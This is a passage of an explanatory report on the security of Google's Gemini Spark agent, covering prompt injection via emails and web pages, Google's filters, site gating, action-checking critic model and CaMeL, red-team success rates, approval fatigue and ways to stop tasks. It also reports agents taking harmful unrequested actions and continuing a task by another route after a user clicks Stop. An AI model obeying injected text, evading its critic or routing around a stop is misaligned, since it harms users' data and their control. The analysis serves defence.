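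A language model receives Google's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the user's words priority, but the labels are part of the same input, and the model learns to follow them from examples. Training makes it more likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it always will.

Banning the model from following any instruction it finds in an email would not help either, because a user may well want Spark to act on some of them, such as a school's notice that parents must return a form by Friday. The agent has to work out which instructions its user would want it to follow, and an attacker will try to make theirs look like one of those.

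Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) acknowledges that the model planning the agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted web content. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* reports a broad consensus among researchers that prompt injection has no reliable fix.

### Willison's three conditions

Willison has a name for the combination of abilities that makes an agent most dangerous here, the "lethal trifecta". His argument runs roughly as follows:

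1. The agent can read private data.
2. The agent reads content that an attacker may have written.
3. The agent can send information to the outside world.
4. Nobody can guarantee that the agent won't follow instructions in the content it reads.
5. Therefore, an attacker may be able to make the agent send out the private data.

The name covers only the first three premises, but the argument also depends on the fourth, which most of Google's defences are meant to weaken.

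Spark reads private data once a user connects Workspace or lets it into a signed-in browser. It also reads a lot of text written by strangers, including web pages, shared documents, responses from MCP servers the user has added, and emails, which anyone can send to a Gmail address. A skill written by someone else can also carry an attack if the user uploads it.

Information can leave a user's accounts in several ways, because Spark can send emails, fill in web forms, edit documents that other people can see, and run code on a remote computer. Google warns that Gemini can choose which sites to visit and can share information from Connected Apps with them. Spark is designed to ask for approval before some of these actions, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

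So Spark meets all three conditions. *Gemini Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Adversa AI, reached the same conclusion about Spark's predecessor, Gemini Agent, in its default configuration.

The argument covers only theft, though, and an attacker who wants to cancel a user's meetings or delete a file in Drive doesn't need any data to leave the account. On the other hand, some of Spark's jobs don't meet all the conditions for theft. If a user uploads twelve card statements and asks for a budget, the agent has private data but little that a stranger could have tampered with, provided it doesn't also browse the web or open the mailbox.

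Google's own list of possible harms is close to Willison's conclusion. Besides compromised software that keeps leaking data, the October version of its help page gives three examples of what a malicious instruction could lead to. It could tell an agent to:

- post private information from the user's emails or documents on a public website
- send the user's Gmail messages to an outside service without the user knowing
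- expose insights about the user drawn from connected apps

All four end with data leaving the account.

In May, Willison warned of a "challenger disaster" for agent security. The comparison is apt because engineers had found damage to the seals in shuttle booster rockets before Challenger's last flight, but managers grew used to it as shuttles kept coming home safely. If the analogy holds, Spark's first six months without a public disaster are weak evidence that it is safe, though they are also what one would expect if Google's defences work.

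### Training and filters

Google's defences act at different points between the arrival of a hostile email and the completion of a harmful action. The earliest is training the model. According to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), Google reproduces each attack in its catalogue, uses software to generate many variants, and trains Gemini to ignore them while still doing what the user asked. Gavish reports that this has lowered the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures.

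Google also adds reminders while the model is running. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes surrounding outside content with security instructions that tell the model to stick to the user's task. Chrome uses a similar technique called *spotlighting*. Reminders are easy to add, but they help only to the extent that the model follows them, and they are needed because the model doesn't reliably follow the right instructions.

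Filters help the model detect malicious instructions. Those that scan emails and files are *classifiers*, smaller models trained to recognise such instructions. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, when Gemini finds something suspicious, it warns the user and then either declines to use any of the content or answers without the suspicious part. In Chrome, a classifier checks every page the agent sees while the main model plans its next step, and blocks actions based on content it has flagged.

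Parker concedes that the Chrome classifier can't flag everything. An ordinary email might say "Please forward this invoice to your accountant," and a hostile version might differ only in the accountant's address. A filter that blocked all such sentences would make the agent useless for office work.

A few of Google's measures don't depend on judging the text. Gemini won't display images from outside addresses, because requesting an image can pass information to whoever runs the server. Chrome limits the web addresses that the model composes to known, public ones, for much the same reason. These rules are *deterministic*, meaning that they give the same result every time, however persuasive an email is. However, they cover only the routes of attack that somebody anticipated.

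### Limits on sites and a second model

Chrome's next defence limits where a misled agent can act. For each task, software called a gating function decides which *origins* (roughly, website addresses) are relevant. In the design Parker describes, the agent can only read origins on one list, but can read, click and type on those on a second list. An agent booking a table might be allowed to read a restaurant guide but type only on the booking site. If an advert on the page comes from an origin on neither list, the model doesn't receive it.

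The gating function must approve any new site before the main model can visit it. The function never reads untrusted web content, so an attacker can't use text on a web page to manipulate it. Hostile text in the restaurant guide therefore shouldn't be able to send the agent to the user's bank.

Parker says Google launched with a simpler version that kept only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act, and planned to adjust the system as it saw how the restrictions interfered with people's tasks. By August 2026, Berschadski (2026) was describing in *Future Mode Part 2* a system that limited the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but did not say whether the two separate lists were in use.

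Site limits do less against an attack that stays within sites relevant to the task. A review containing hostile instructions may appear on the shop page where the user wants to buy something. An attacker's email arrives in Gmail, and the stolen data can leave through Gmail too. Parker says Chrome also sorts the agent's other tools into those that read and those that write, and checks that each call suits the task. This would help here if Spark does the same when it works through Connected Apps.

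A second model, Chrome's *User Alignment Critic*, then checks whether each action the main model plans serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but none of the raw web content. The critic should approve adding a T-shirt to the cart if the user asked for one, but it should veto sending a message to an unknown address and prompt the main model to plan again. After repeated failures, the main model can hand the task back to the user.

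This design is sensible because two models that read different things are less likely to fail together. But an attacker can still influence the critic indirectly. Parker claims that web content cannot poison it "directly", but the critic judges proposals from a model that has read the hostile page, and each veto gives that model a chance to try again. The critic also has little information for detecting a harmful action that resembles the right one, such as buying a T-shirt from a fraudulent seller instead of a legitimate one.

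### CaMeL

Google's AI research laboratory, DeepMind, has worked on a stricter design called CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL extends Willison's earlier idea of having one model plan and act while a separate one handles untrusted content.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a signed lease to the address in the landlord's latest email. CaMeL would handle it like this:

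1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the landlord's latest email, extract the address, send the lease there.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan. It labels the address with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before the lease goes out, a fixed policy looks at the requested action and the labels, and allows or denies it.

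If the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's tax returns as well, the system doesn't carry them out, because the planning model never reads them and the plan has no step for tax returns.

Separating the two models does not protect against a false address in the email, because the agent would carry out the planned step using that address. CaMeL therefore labels the data. A policy could then refuse to send a private document to an address found in an email, or allow it only if the address is already in the user's contacts.

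*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents working together, points out that this guarantee is limited, because untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches is followed. For example, a user might ask the agent to book Tuesday if the garage is free and Wednesday otherwise. A false message could then make the agent book the wrong day, but it couldn't add a third option.

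CaMeL makes an agent less flexible because it suits jobs whose steps the agent can write down before reading anything. It doesn't suit a request like "Go through my inbox and deal with whatever needs doing", because the right steps depend on what is in the emails. Unfortunately, such requests are much of what people want an agent like Spark for.

### Which of these defences protect Spark

Google has written a lot about protecting Gemini from prompt injection but little about protecting Spark. When Spark gained access to signed-in Chrome accounts in July, Coimbra and Dsilva said only that this happened "while protecting against threats like prompt injection". The table separates Google's statements that name Spark from those about related products.

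| Defence | What Google says about Spark | What Google says about related products |
|---|---|---|
| Training against known attacks | Spark runs on Gemini models | Google trains Gemini models this way |
| Filters for malicious content | Spark has prompt-injection filters; few details | Described for Workspace, the Gemini app and Chrome |
| Limits on sites and actions | Spark browses only where the task requires | Chrome auto browse uses lists of permitted origins |
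| Separate model that checks actions | Not mentioned on the October help page | Part of Chrome auto browse |
| CaMeL | Not mentioned on the October help page | Partly inspired the model that checks actions in Chrome |

The critic and the origin lists presumably apply when Spark works in the user's own Chrome, since it does so through auto browse. Berschadski describes both as part of auto browse and mentions Spark's Chrome connection in the same post. It is less clear whether they also apply in the remote browser, or when Spark reads Gmail through a Connected App without a browser. The Gmail case matters a good deal because email is the easiest way for a stranger to put text in front of the agent.

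Google calls the listed protections "just some ways" it guards against injection, so there may be others. It also says they don't guarantee protection against all risks.

### Attacks on earlier Gemini assistants

No confirmed prompt-injection attack on Spark itself had come to light by early December 2026. Researchers have, however, repeatedly succeeded against other Gemini assistants.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated attacks on Gemini assistants already in public use, including attacks delivered through calendar invitations. It rated most of the threats it analysed as high risk or worse. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, reported on 4 June a second round of attacks, which used the phone notifications that Gemini can read aloud. Kaspersky attributes both rounds to the security company SafeBreach and says that Google has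 fixed the flaws. It also describes how the researchers got around checks that Google had added against earlier attacks.

The researchers' attacks succeeded more than once against products with several layers of defence, though this does not prove that Spark has the same flaws.

### What the tests measured

Around the time Spark launched, VentureBeat published a table comparing what the large AI companies had published about prompt injection. Anthropic had reported results for four kinds of agent, but the table listed no published injection test for Gemini 3.x.

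Outsiders had already tested an older Gemini model's resistance to hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent perform a particular harmful action, and usually also had to leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. The second requirement is realistic because few users read the full log of an agent's actions.

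Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5% of attack attempts succeeding, compared with 0.5% for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's rate rose to 16.2% when it operated a computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Participants succeeded against it at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted.

The organisers then reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. By autumn 2026, according to Kurakin and colleagues, Google's safety report for Gemini 4 put the success rate of attacks carried over from the competition below 1% for recent Gemini models.

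That is a large improvement, but it may overstate how well the newer models resist attacks. Gray Swan gives each laboratory the attacks that worked on its models so that it can strengthen those models. A low score on old attacks shows that Google has dealt with those attacks, but is weaker evidence that its models can resist new ones.

Two studies from October 2026 show that results depend heavily on the test. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 20.2% of runs against a preview of Gemini 3 Flash and 41.9% against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model. The first figure comes from only 94 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. The study also found that an agent can resist an attack but still fail to complete the user's task. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of only 8.4%, but its task completion score fell from 75.0%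 to 52.6% when attacks were present.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared attacks whose goals were fixed in advance with attacks that aimed for something close to what the user had asked for. On one set of tasks, fixed-goal attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash never worked on the first try and worked 1.5% of the time within three tries. Attacks that aimed for a slightly wrong version of the user's task worked 5.4% of the time on the first try and 10.9% within three. For harmful versions of the task, the rates were 2.1% and 4.1%. This is a problem for any defence that checks whether an action fits the user's task, because these actions nearly do.

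### An attacker that learns

The most worrying measurements come from Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who wanted to know whether attacks' low scores on older tests meant that injection was nearly solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has a task, such as booking a tutoring session, and access to an unrelated tool, such as one for recording blood pressure. The attacker's text appears in the result of the agent's most recent step. The attack succeeds if the agent then uses the unrelated tool almost exactly as the attacker specified.

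Most of these goals are harmless because the researchers wanted to test only whether the model kept to its user's instructions. A model may refuse a harmful action because it recognises the harm, even if it would have followed a stranger's instructions to do something innocent.

For the attacker they used 16 AI agents, in eight teams of two. Each agent could test up to 20 attacks, making 320 in all, and could see how the target had responded. The agents shared notes, looked at each other's best attempts and improved on them. With Gemini 4 Argon doing the attacking, at least one attempt worked in this share of scenarios:

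| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always withstood three attempts in *On Task, Off Track*. The scenarios were different, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between 1.5% and 94% is large.

For Argon, the attack success rate rose from 13% after 150 attempts to 34% after 320. If every attempt had the same chance of success, it would have reached about 26%. The attackers may have been learning as they went, though with only 100 scenarios the difference could be luck.

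Attackers also did better when they ran on a stronger model. The Flash models almost never beat Argon within 150 attempts, while two freely downloadable Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, beat it in about 3% of scenarios. The same two models beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in roughly 90% of scenarios. Criminals limited to downloadable models in December 2026 would therefore have found Argon a hard target and Gemini 3.6 Flash an easy one.

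These numbers don't measure Spark's failure rate, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google puts around its models. A critic that checks whether an action fits the task would probably have stopped an agent from recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The researchers also didn't test Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Spark launched with, or Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google named in November as the model for the free version.

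A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing a real product, because the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service with its surrounding defences left on. Using GLM-5.3 as the attacker and at most 25 attempts, they succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, while an existing attack tool succeeded in 2. These rates are low, but they reflect a modest effort with a weaker attacker.

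### How low is low enough?

Parker describes the aim of Google's layered defences as making attacks "difficult and costly", and Gavish writes that injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Much of everyday security also reduces risk without eliminating it. Google says Gmail automatically blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and people rely on email although some of the rest reaches them.

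Combined layers can also stop more attacks than any one layer. If a filter, the model and the critic each let through one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would pass all three.

A determined attacker who can test against the whole system will keep looking for text that passes every layer and send only that, rather than picking attacks at random. Spark is now free in most of the world, so almost anyone can open an account to test on. Google may notice and block such accounts, but it would have to tell them apart from a very large number of legitimate ones.

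Even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who sends the same email to a million people whose agents will read it can expect about a thousand victims. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about agents that may process thousands of outside items a day. An attacker with a single target, however, would need to send about 700 emails for an even chance of success, assuming each email's chance is independent, and Gmail's spam filter would probably catch some of them.

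Google can change its defences quickly, which is a better reply to this than the success rates. Gavish describes a central system of rules that Google can update faster than it can retrain a model, and Chrome updates itself. A new attack might therefore stop working everywhere within days, which limits how long an attacker can profit from it, but only if somebody notices the attack. The Gray Swan competition suggests that many attacks can leave the user with a normal-looking reply and no reason to report a problem.

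On balance, the critics are right that a low average success rate for attacks tells a user little about how the agent will fare against a determined attacker. The DeepMind experiment shows how quickly a low rate can rise. Defences that don't depend on the model resisting persuasion deserve more trust, such as a rule that the agent can't type on the bank's website at all. Kurakin and colleagues similarly conclude that defences should not rely on strengthening the model alone.

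Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the task. If an injected instruction makes Spark archive the wrong newsletters, the user can restore them, but no one can recall a medical letter that Spark has sent to a stranger. Some people will reasonably accept the first risk every day and refuse the second even if it is very unlikely. At present, Spark's single connection to Workspace makes it difficult to accept one without the other.

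Google could narrow the disagreement by publishing a test of Spark as people use it, with every defence switched on and an attacker that learns from its failures. Google already has such an attacker. Some attacks would probably still succeed, since Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, published in October, describes agent security as an unsolved problem.

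## When the agent asks first, and when it does not

If a planted instruction gets past every filter, or the agent makes a mistake, the user may still be able to stop the resulting action. In its July announcement for Australia, Google said Spark is "designed to ask you first before performing high-stakes actions", and gave spending money and sending emails as examples.

Google's post on X says Spark is "designed to check with you before taking major actions". "Designed to" describes what Google built Spark to do, and leaves open that it will sometimes fail. Some of the press dropped those words. On the day Google announced the agent, Brown (2026), in *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*, quoted the post but also reported Google as stressing that Spark would "never" take such actions without checking first. Someone who believes the "never" has no reason to look through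 their sent mail or card statements for things they didn't approve.

### A warning in the app's code

Shortly before the announcement, reporters took apart a test version of Google's app and found unreleased text about Spark. According to 9to5Google's *‘Gemini Spark’ is Google’s upcoming AI agent in the Gemini app*, Google described the agent in that text as experimental. Google also wrote that Spark is designed to ask for permission before sensitive actions, but warned in the same sentence that it "may do things like share your info or make purchases without asking".

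It is unclear whether any user saw this warning. 9to5Google cautions that Google may never release what is found in its code. The 24 October version of Google's help page includes, almost word for word, the neighbouring list of personal details that Spark may share with third parties, but not the sentence about purchases. It tells users more generally that Gemini "can make mistakes and do unexpected things". The page on auto browse makes users responsible for Gemini's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. It is also unclear what the set-up screen has said since the November relaunch.

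The warning in the code was more useful than the general one because it listed two specific things to watch for. But it dates from May, and Google has changed the agent considerably since then, so it is weak evidence of how often Spark fails to ask today.

### Which actions need approval

The October help page gives the fullest account of when Spark asks. It predates the relaunch, so details may have changed.

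| What Spark does | Actions |
|---|---|
| Asks for approval | Sending messages; making purchases; submitting web forms; modifying the user's data; editing shared documents, spreadsheets and presentations; using "Sign in with Google"; starting a browsing task |
| Hands the browser to the user | Entering passwords or payment details; signing in to sites without "Sign in with Google" |
| Goes ahead without asking | Bulk changes to private to-dos in Google Tasks |

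The entry "modifying your data" is the hardest to interpret. Read literally, it would cover even archiving a newsletter or adding a row to a private spreadsheet, but Spark probably makes many changes to private files without asking for approval each time. One prompt that Google suggested to Australians has Spark "automatically" add the details of each new flight or hotel booking to a spreadsheet, which suggests that the user doesn't have to approve every row. Google explicitly requires a review of planned edits only for shared files, and it doesn't say which changes to private files need approval.

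Google makes an explicit exception for Google Tasks. It advises users to review their request before submitting it, so the last check comes before the agent has done anything.

Handing the browser to the user is a stronger safeguard than asking for approval, because a user can approve a purchase with a careless click but is unlikely to type in a card number without noticing. However, Google says only that Gemini "may" pause for this, and the user doesn't always have to type anything, since Password Manager can, with permission, fill in a saved password.

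Spark sometimes hands the final step to the user instead of asking for approval and completing it itself. When Spark gained access to Chrome in July, Android Authority described the agent as preparing a booking and then returning it to the user for final confirmation. In November, Rijo reported that the agent still sometimes left the last click to the user.

Email drafts work similarly, since nothing is sent until the user presses "Send". Three of Google's six suggestions for Australians have Spark draft emails, and none has it send one. Leaving the sending to the user is a sensible way to use the agent.

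### Approvals that last

A user can grant some approvals once and leave them in place. These include Chrome's connection to Spark, sign-ins with saved passwords on particular sites, and "Always allow" for apps on a Mac.

These approvals all concern access. Approving an action in advance would be a bigger step, for example letting Spark send any email to a particular colleague without asking. The October page describes no such option for emails or web forms. For purchases, Newsroom America reports that users can set a spending cap in advance, which at least limits what an approval can cost.

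Google may have added more since. Its help index lists a newer page on browser and app permissions, but the title doesn't show whether they can cover actions as well as access. Google does offer lasting approval in another product, a coding agent for Android developers. According to *Manage agent permissions*, developers can choose "Allow" for a single task or "Always allow" for "trusted, repeated workflows". Those permissions can cover running commands and changing files.

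Lasting approval is convenient for someone who sends the same report to the same colleague every Friday. The risk is that the approval will still apply if one week's report contains somebody's salary, which the user may not have considered when granting it.

### What has to go right

Google's case for confirmation is that the user stays in control, because nothing serious happens without their agreement. For this to be true of a particular action, four conditions have to hold:

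1. The software recognises that the action needs approval.
2. The request shows what will actually happen.
3. The user reads the request and understands it.
4. Refusing stops the action.

Spark can most easily recognise an action that needs the user's approval when it works through a Connected App. Sending a message in Gmail is a distinct operation, so Google could write a fixed rule that makes Spark ask every time. On a website, Spark has to work out what a button does. "Continue" might open the next page of a form or place the order. Spark is probably more likely to fail to ask on a website than in Gmail, though Google has published no figures on either.

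How much Spark shows users when it asks for approval depends on the action. Google tells users to review the plan before a browsing task and check that Gemini has correctly understood their prompt and personal information. For shared files, users review the actual edits. According to Google's changelog, notifications have included more detail since 13 July when Spark needs the user's input. Google doesn't say how much of an email or its attachments Spark shows in a request.

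Google doesn't explain what Spark does after a user refuses a request, but when a user stops it from browsing in Chrome, it looks for another way to continue the task. If a user refuses to let it email a hotel, it could reasonably try the hotel's contact form instead. Spark should ask again before submitting the form, since that is on the list of actions that need approval, so the user can still prevent the message but may have to refuse twice. Refusing also doesn't undo any steps Spark took before it asked.

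### The right client and the wrong invoice

Suppose a freelance designer asks Spark to send a client the October invoice. Spark writes a polite message to the correct client but attaches a different client's invoice, which shows that other client's name, address and prices. Spark then asks the designer to approve the message.

Spark asks for approval before sending the email, and refusing would presumably stop it. But if the request shows the recipient, the message and a file called "invoice-1042.pdf", the designer would have to remember invoice numbers to spot a mistake, so even a careful reader could approve it.

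The designer could still catch the mistake by opening the file from Spark's work panel, which lists the files the agent has read or changed. But people have little reason to take that extra step when the request looks normal. Google could make the check much easier by showing the first page of every attachment inside the request.

The designer can catch the mistake, but only if the request includes the detail that is wrong. A stricter filter wouldn't help much, as with the lease sent to the wrong Anna.

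### A lapsed insurance policy

In other cases, Spark does harm without asking first. Suppose someone asks Spark to delete every to-do that their email shows they have already done. Spark searches the mailbox and finds a receipt from their insurer. The receipt is for car insurance, but Spark takes it as proof that they have paid for their home insurance too, and deletes that reminder along with 30 others. They miss the payment and their home insurance lapses.

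Spark has read some email and made bulk changes to private to-dos, which Google says it can do without confirmation. It has not sent any messages, spent any money or filled in any forms. The user's attentiveness made no difference, because there was no confirmation request to read.

Google says Spark also shows its plan and progress. That would help if the agent had misunderstood the request, but here the plan would be to find the finished to-dos and delete them, as the user asked. The error is in one of the 31 matches. Google's advice to review the request before submitting it doesn't help either, because the request was correct.

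Google should probably require approval for bulk deletions in Google Tasks. But a user shown a list of 31 items, 30 of them correct, might well approve it after reading the first five. It would help more if Spark showed the receipt next to each reminder it proposed to delete, or moved the reminders to a list from which the user could restore them.

### How often people click yes

Some of the evidence on how carefully people read such requests comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Programmers can put it in a manual mode, in which it stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

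Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. It also describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, users were approving 97% of requests. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, adds that people often approve so fast that it looks more like clicking through than reviewing.

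A user with a high approval rate may still be reviewing requests carefully. If 97% of an agent's proposals are good, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research supplier, completed programming tasks in a test environment, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese report *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*. Partway through each session, one permission request was swapped for an obviously dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the request had changed.

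Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Anthropic's *auto mode*, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, stopped 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that testers had let through and missed only 6 that testers had stopped.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after more than 50 requests. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, although the testers who got through that many requests may have been faster clickers from the start. Fatigue can't explain all the misses, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

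The testers had less at stake than someone protecting their own files, so real users may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison. It published the number in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that auto mode was replacing manual approval for most subscribers, and a poor result for people supported that decision. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) argues instead that Anthropic had less commercial reason than any other company to make the number look bad.

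According to Anthropic data reported by 华尔街见闻, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had, by June 2026, written their own rules for commands it could run without asking. Nearly half of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. Someone who grows tired of requests may thus give lasting approval to much more than the action that was annoying them.

### How far Spark resembles a coding tool

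A programmer using Claude Code in manual mode can see dozens of approval requests in an afternoon, many for harmless commands. Spark asks about fewer kinds of actions. Someone who has it send two emails a day would see about 60 email requests a month, spread out enough that the user might still give each one some attention.

The requests are also easier to understand. Many people couldn't tell a dangerous command from a safe one, even with plenty of time, but almost anyone can see that an email is going to the wrong person. Both differences suggest that Spark's users should catch more than 13.6% of serious mistakes, at least when the mistake is visible in the request.

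Other differences point the opposite way. The testers were professionals doing paid work, while Spark has been open since 2 December to free accounts in about 190 countries and territories, and its users may get a notification while cooking dinner. Spark also asks before every browsing task, however trivial. A person who starts five such tasks a day will approve about 150 a month, not counting forms or purchases, and nearly all will be fine. This could train them to approve a request for $400 in the same way.

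So the 13.6% isn't an estimate for Spark, but the experiment does show that a person's approval can be a much weaker safeguard than it appears, even when the danger is obvious and the person is being paid. Google could run the same test on Spark by showing volunteers a wrong recipient or a wrong attachment and counting how many refuse.

### Asking less often

The natural response to these figures is for Spark to ask about fewer actions. If it interrupts people only for serious ones, they should take each interruption more seriously. Google's promise to ask about "high-stakes" actions reflects this idea.

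Anthropic's figures give it some support. Claude Code can present a plan for a whole job before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single requests, so they evidently do engage with plans. But they may reject a plan because they want a different approach rather than because they spotted a danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how many harmful plans they catch.

Early in the experiment, most testers who had seen few requests still approved the dangerous command, though they stopped it about three times as often as those who had seen more than 50. Fewer requests probably help, but they are unlikely to be enough unless people can check each one at a glance.

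Asking less often also makes the user more dependent on the software's judgement. Suppose Spark cuts a user's approval requests from 100 a month to 10. The user loses nothing if Spark sorts the actions correctly, but if it wrongly treats a serious action as routine, the user loses even the small chance of catching it that a request would have given. An automatic reviewer can catch some of these mistakes, as auto mode does for Claude Code and the User Alignment Critic does for Chrome's auto browse.

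Some evidence from real use suggests that this works. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its security systems had flagged in May and June, looking for seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't clearly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. It found them in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A model also rated the severity of the actions. Even so, the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment.

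*Unless* concludes that oversight should consist of boundaries that somebody sets in advance and the system enforces, with a record of what happened inside them. This is persuasive for dangers that anyone would recognise, because a fixed rule doesn't become less effective over time. But Spark couldn't have used a rule written in advance to work out which invoice belonged to which client, and an automatic reviewer probably wouldn't have caught the mistake either. It is still worth asking for the user's approval to prevent mistakes of that kind, even if people often give it too easily.

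Google has also tried grouping requests. Its *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes "Confirm all" and "Decline all" buttons in Spark's predecessor. If the designer had 12 invoices to send, clicking "Confirm all" would save 11 interruptions, but a wrong attachment would be easier to miss in a list of 12.

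## Leaving the agent to work unwatched

*Supervision* means that the user watches, corrects, stops and undoes the agent's work throughout a task. It depends on the user, whereas a confirmation covers a single action and the agent has to ask for it. For example, someone who notices on Tuesday that Spark has been filing invoices under the wrong client since Friday is supervising it, even if Spark never asked about the invoices.

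### While the user sleeps

In July, Google told Australians that Spark gets work done "even while you're sleeping". But in the 24 October version of its help page, Google calls active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk" when using the agent. It advises people not to schedule tasks they find sensitive, and warns that they may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

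The two statements are compatible if people leave Spark alone with harmless tasks and watch it do the rest, but Google wants users to watch a wide range of tasks. It asks them to be "extra watchful" when a task is important, when a mistake could be a problem, and when Spark uses connected apps such as Workspace. All six prompts that Google suggested to Australians use Workspace, and three of them start without the user, either at a set time or when an email arrives. One runs every Friday at 8:00 and may add events to the user's calendar. Anyone who followed the advice literally would have to be at their screen every Friday morning, which defeats the purpose of scheduling the task.

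In the first sentence of its help page for Gemini Agent, Spark's forerunner, Google described the agent as handling multi-step tasks "with your supervision". The page for Spark instead opens with automation and explains the need for supervision further down.

Since August, people have also been able to start Spark's tasks by voice. The Next Web's *Gemini Live gains agentic tasks, voice inbox control and personal intelligence* (2026) reports that Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, can pass a spoken request to Spark, which may then work on it for days with the app closed. Google's *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* describes someone getting ready in the morning who asks for event invitations to be turned into family calendar entries with driving times, which Spark does in the background. Google presents not needing to know which tool a request requires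 as an advantage for users, but someone who doesn't know they have started an agent has little reason to check on it later.

### Following a task

The main place to supervise Spark is the *work panel*, which opens beside a task's conversation. It shows the list of files and the steps Spark has completed, is working on and has planned. According to Kerns, the October redesign of the mobile app added a "Scheduled" page showing current and past tasks.

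Users can correct Spark without stopping it. Europa Press quotes Woodward as saying that users can add instructions at any time during a task and that Gemini will ask questions if an instruction is ambiguous. If Spark is working in the remote browser, the user can open that browser from the work panel, click "Take over task", do a step by hand and then return control.

The panel is more useful for catching mistakes in the plan than mistakes within a step. If a user asks for hotels in Cambridge, England, and the planned steps mention Massachusetts, anyone who looks will see the problem. But a step such as "Update the budget spreadsheet" looks the same whether Spark has entered $85 or $850, and the list of files shows which spreadsheet to open but apparently not which cell changed.

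Spark's notifications asking for input are useful to people who aren't looking at the panel, but Spark sends them only when it detects that it needs input. If it misreads an email without detecting any uncertainty, it won't send one.

Spark can also fail by skipping a scheduled run, which happens if it already has its maximum of 15 tasks under way. The October help page doesn't mention an alert for a skipped run. Someone who relies on Spark to check every morning for a flight delay might take the lack of a message to mean the flight is on time.

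According to the same page's section on turning off Spark, schedules won't run "if your device is off". This conflicts with Google's promise that Spark works with the laptop closed. Google may mean only schedules that need the user's own computer, such as those that sort files on a Mac. A user could test this by scheduling a harmless task overnight with their device off.

### Several ways to stop

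Spark has more than one stop button, and some obvious ways of stopping it don't end the task.

| What the user does | What happens to the task |
|---|---|
| Closes the laptop while Spark is using local Chrome | Spark may continue in the remote browser |
| Clicks "Stop" in Chrome's side panel | Browsing stops; Gemini may switch to the remote browser, try another tool or give up |
| Clicks "Stop" in Spark's text box | The whole task is cancelled |
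| Pauses a schedule | Future runs wait until the user resumes it |
| Turns off Spark | Tasks and schedules pause, and resume when the user turns Spark on again |

Continuing by another route is useful when a website crashes or a laptop battery dies, but not when the user sees Spark enter the wrong address in a form and wants it to stop. Someone in a hurry will probably click the nearest "Stop" button, which for a browsing task may be the one in Chrome. Google could fix this by showing a prompt, when the user clicks that button, with the option to cancel the task too.

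Because schedules resume when the user turns Spark back on, someone with a faulty schedule should pause it before turning off Spark.

Even the right button only prevents further actions and doesn't reverse completed ones. Google tells users who want to undo a change in Workspace to follow the link in Spark's confirmation and fix it themselves in the app concerned. Gmail and Drive keep deleted items in the trash for 30 days, and Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a document, so people can reverse many mistakes if they find them in time. But reversing 200 label changes by hand could take longer than the original job.

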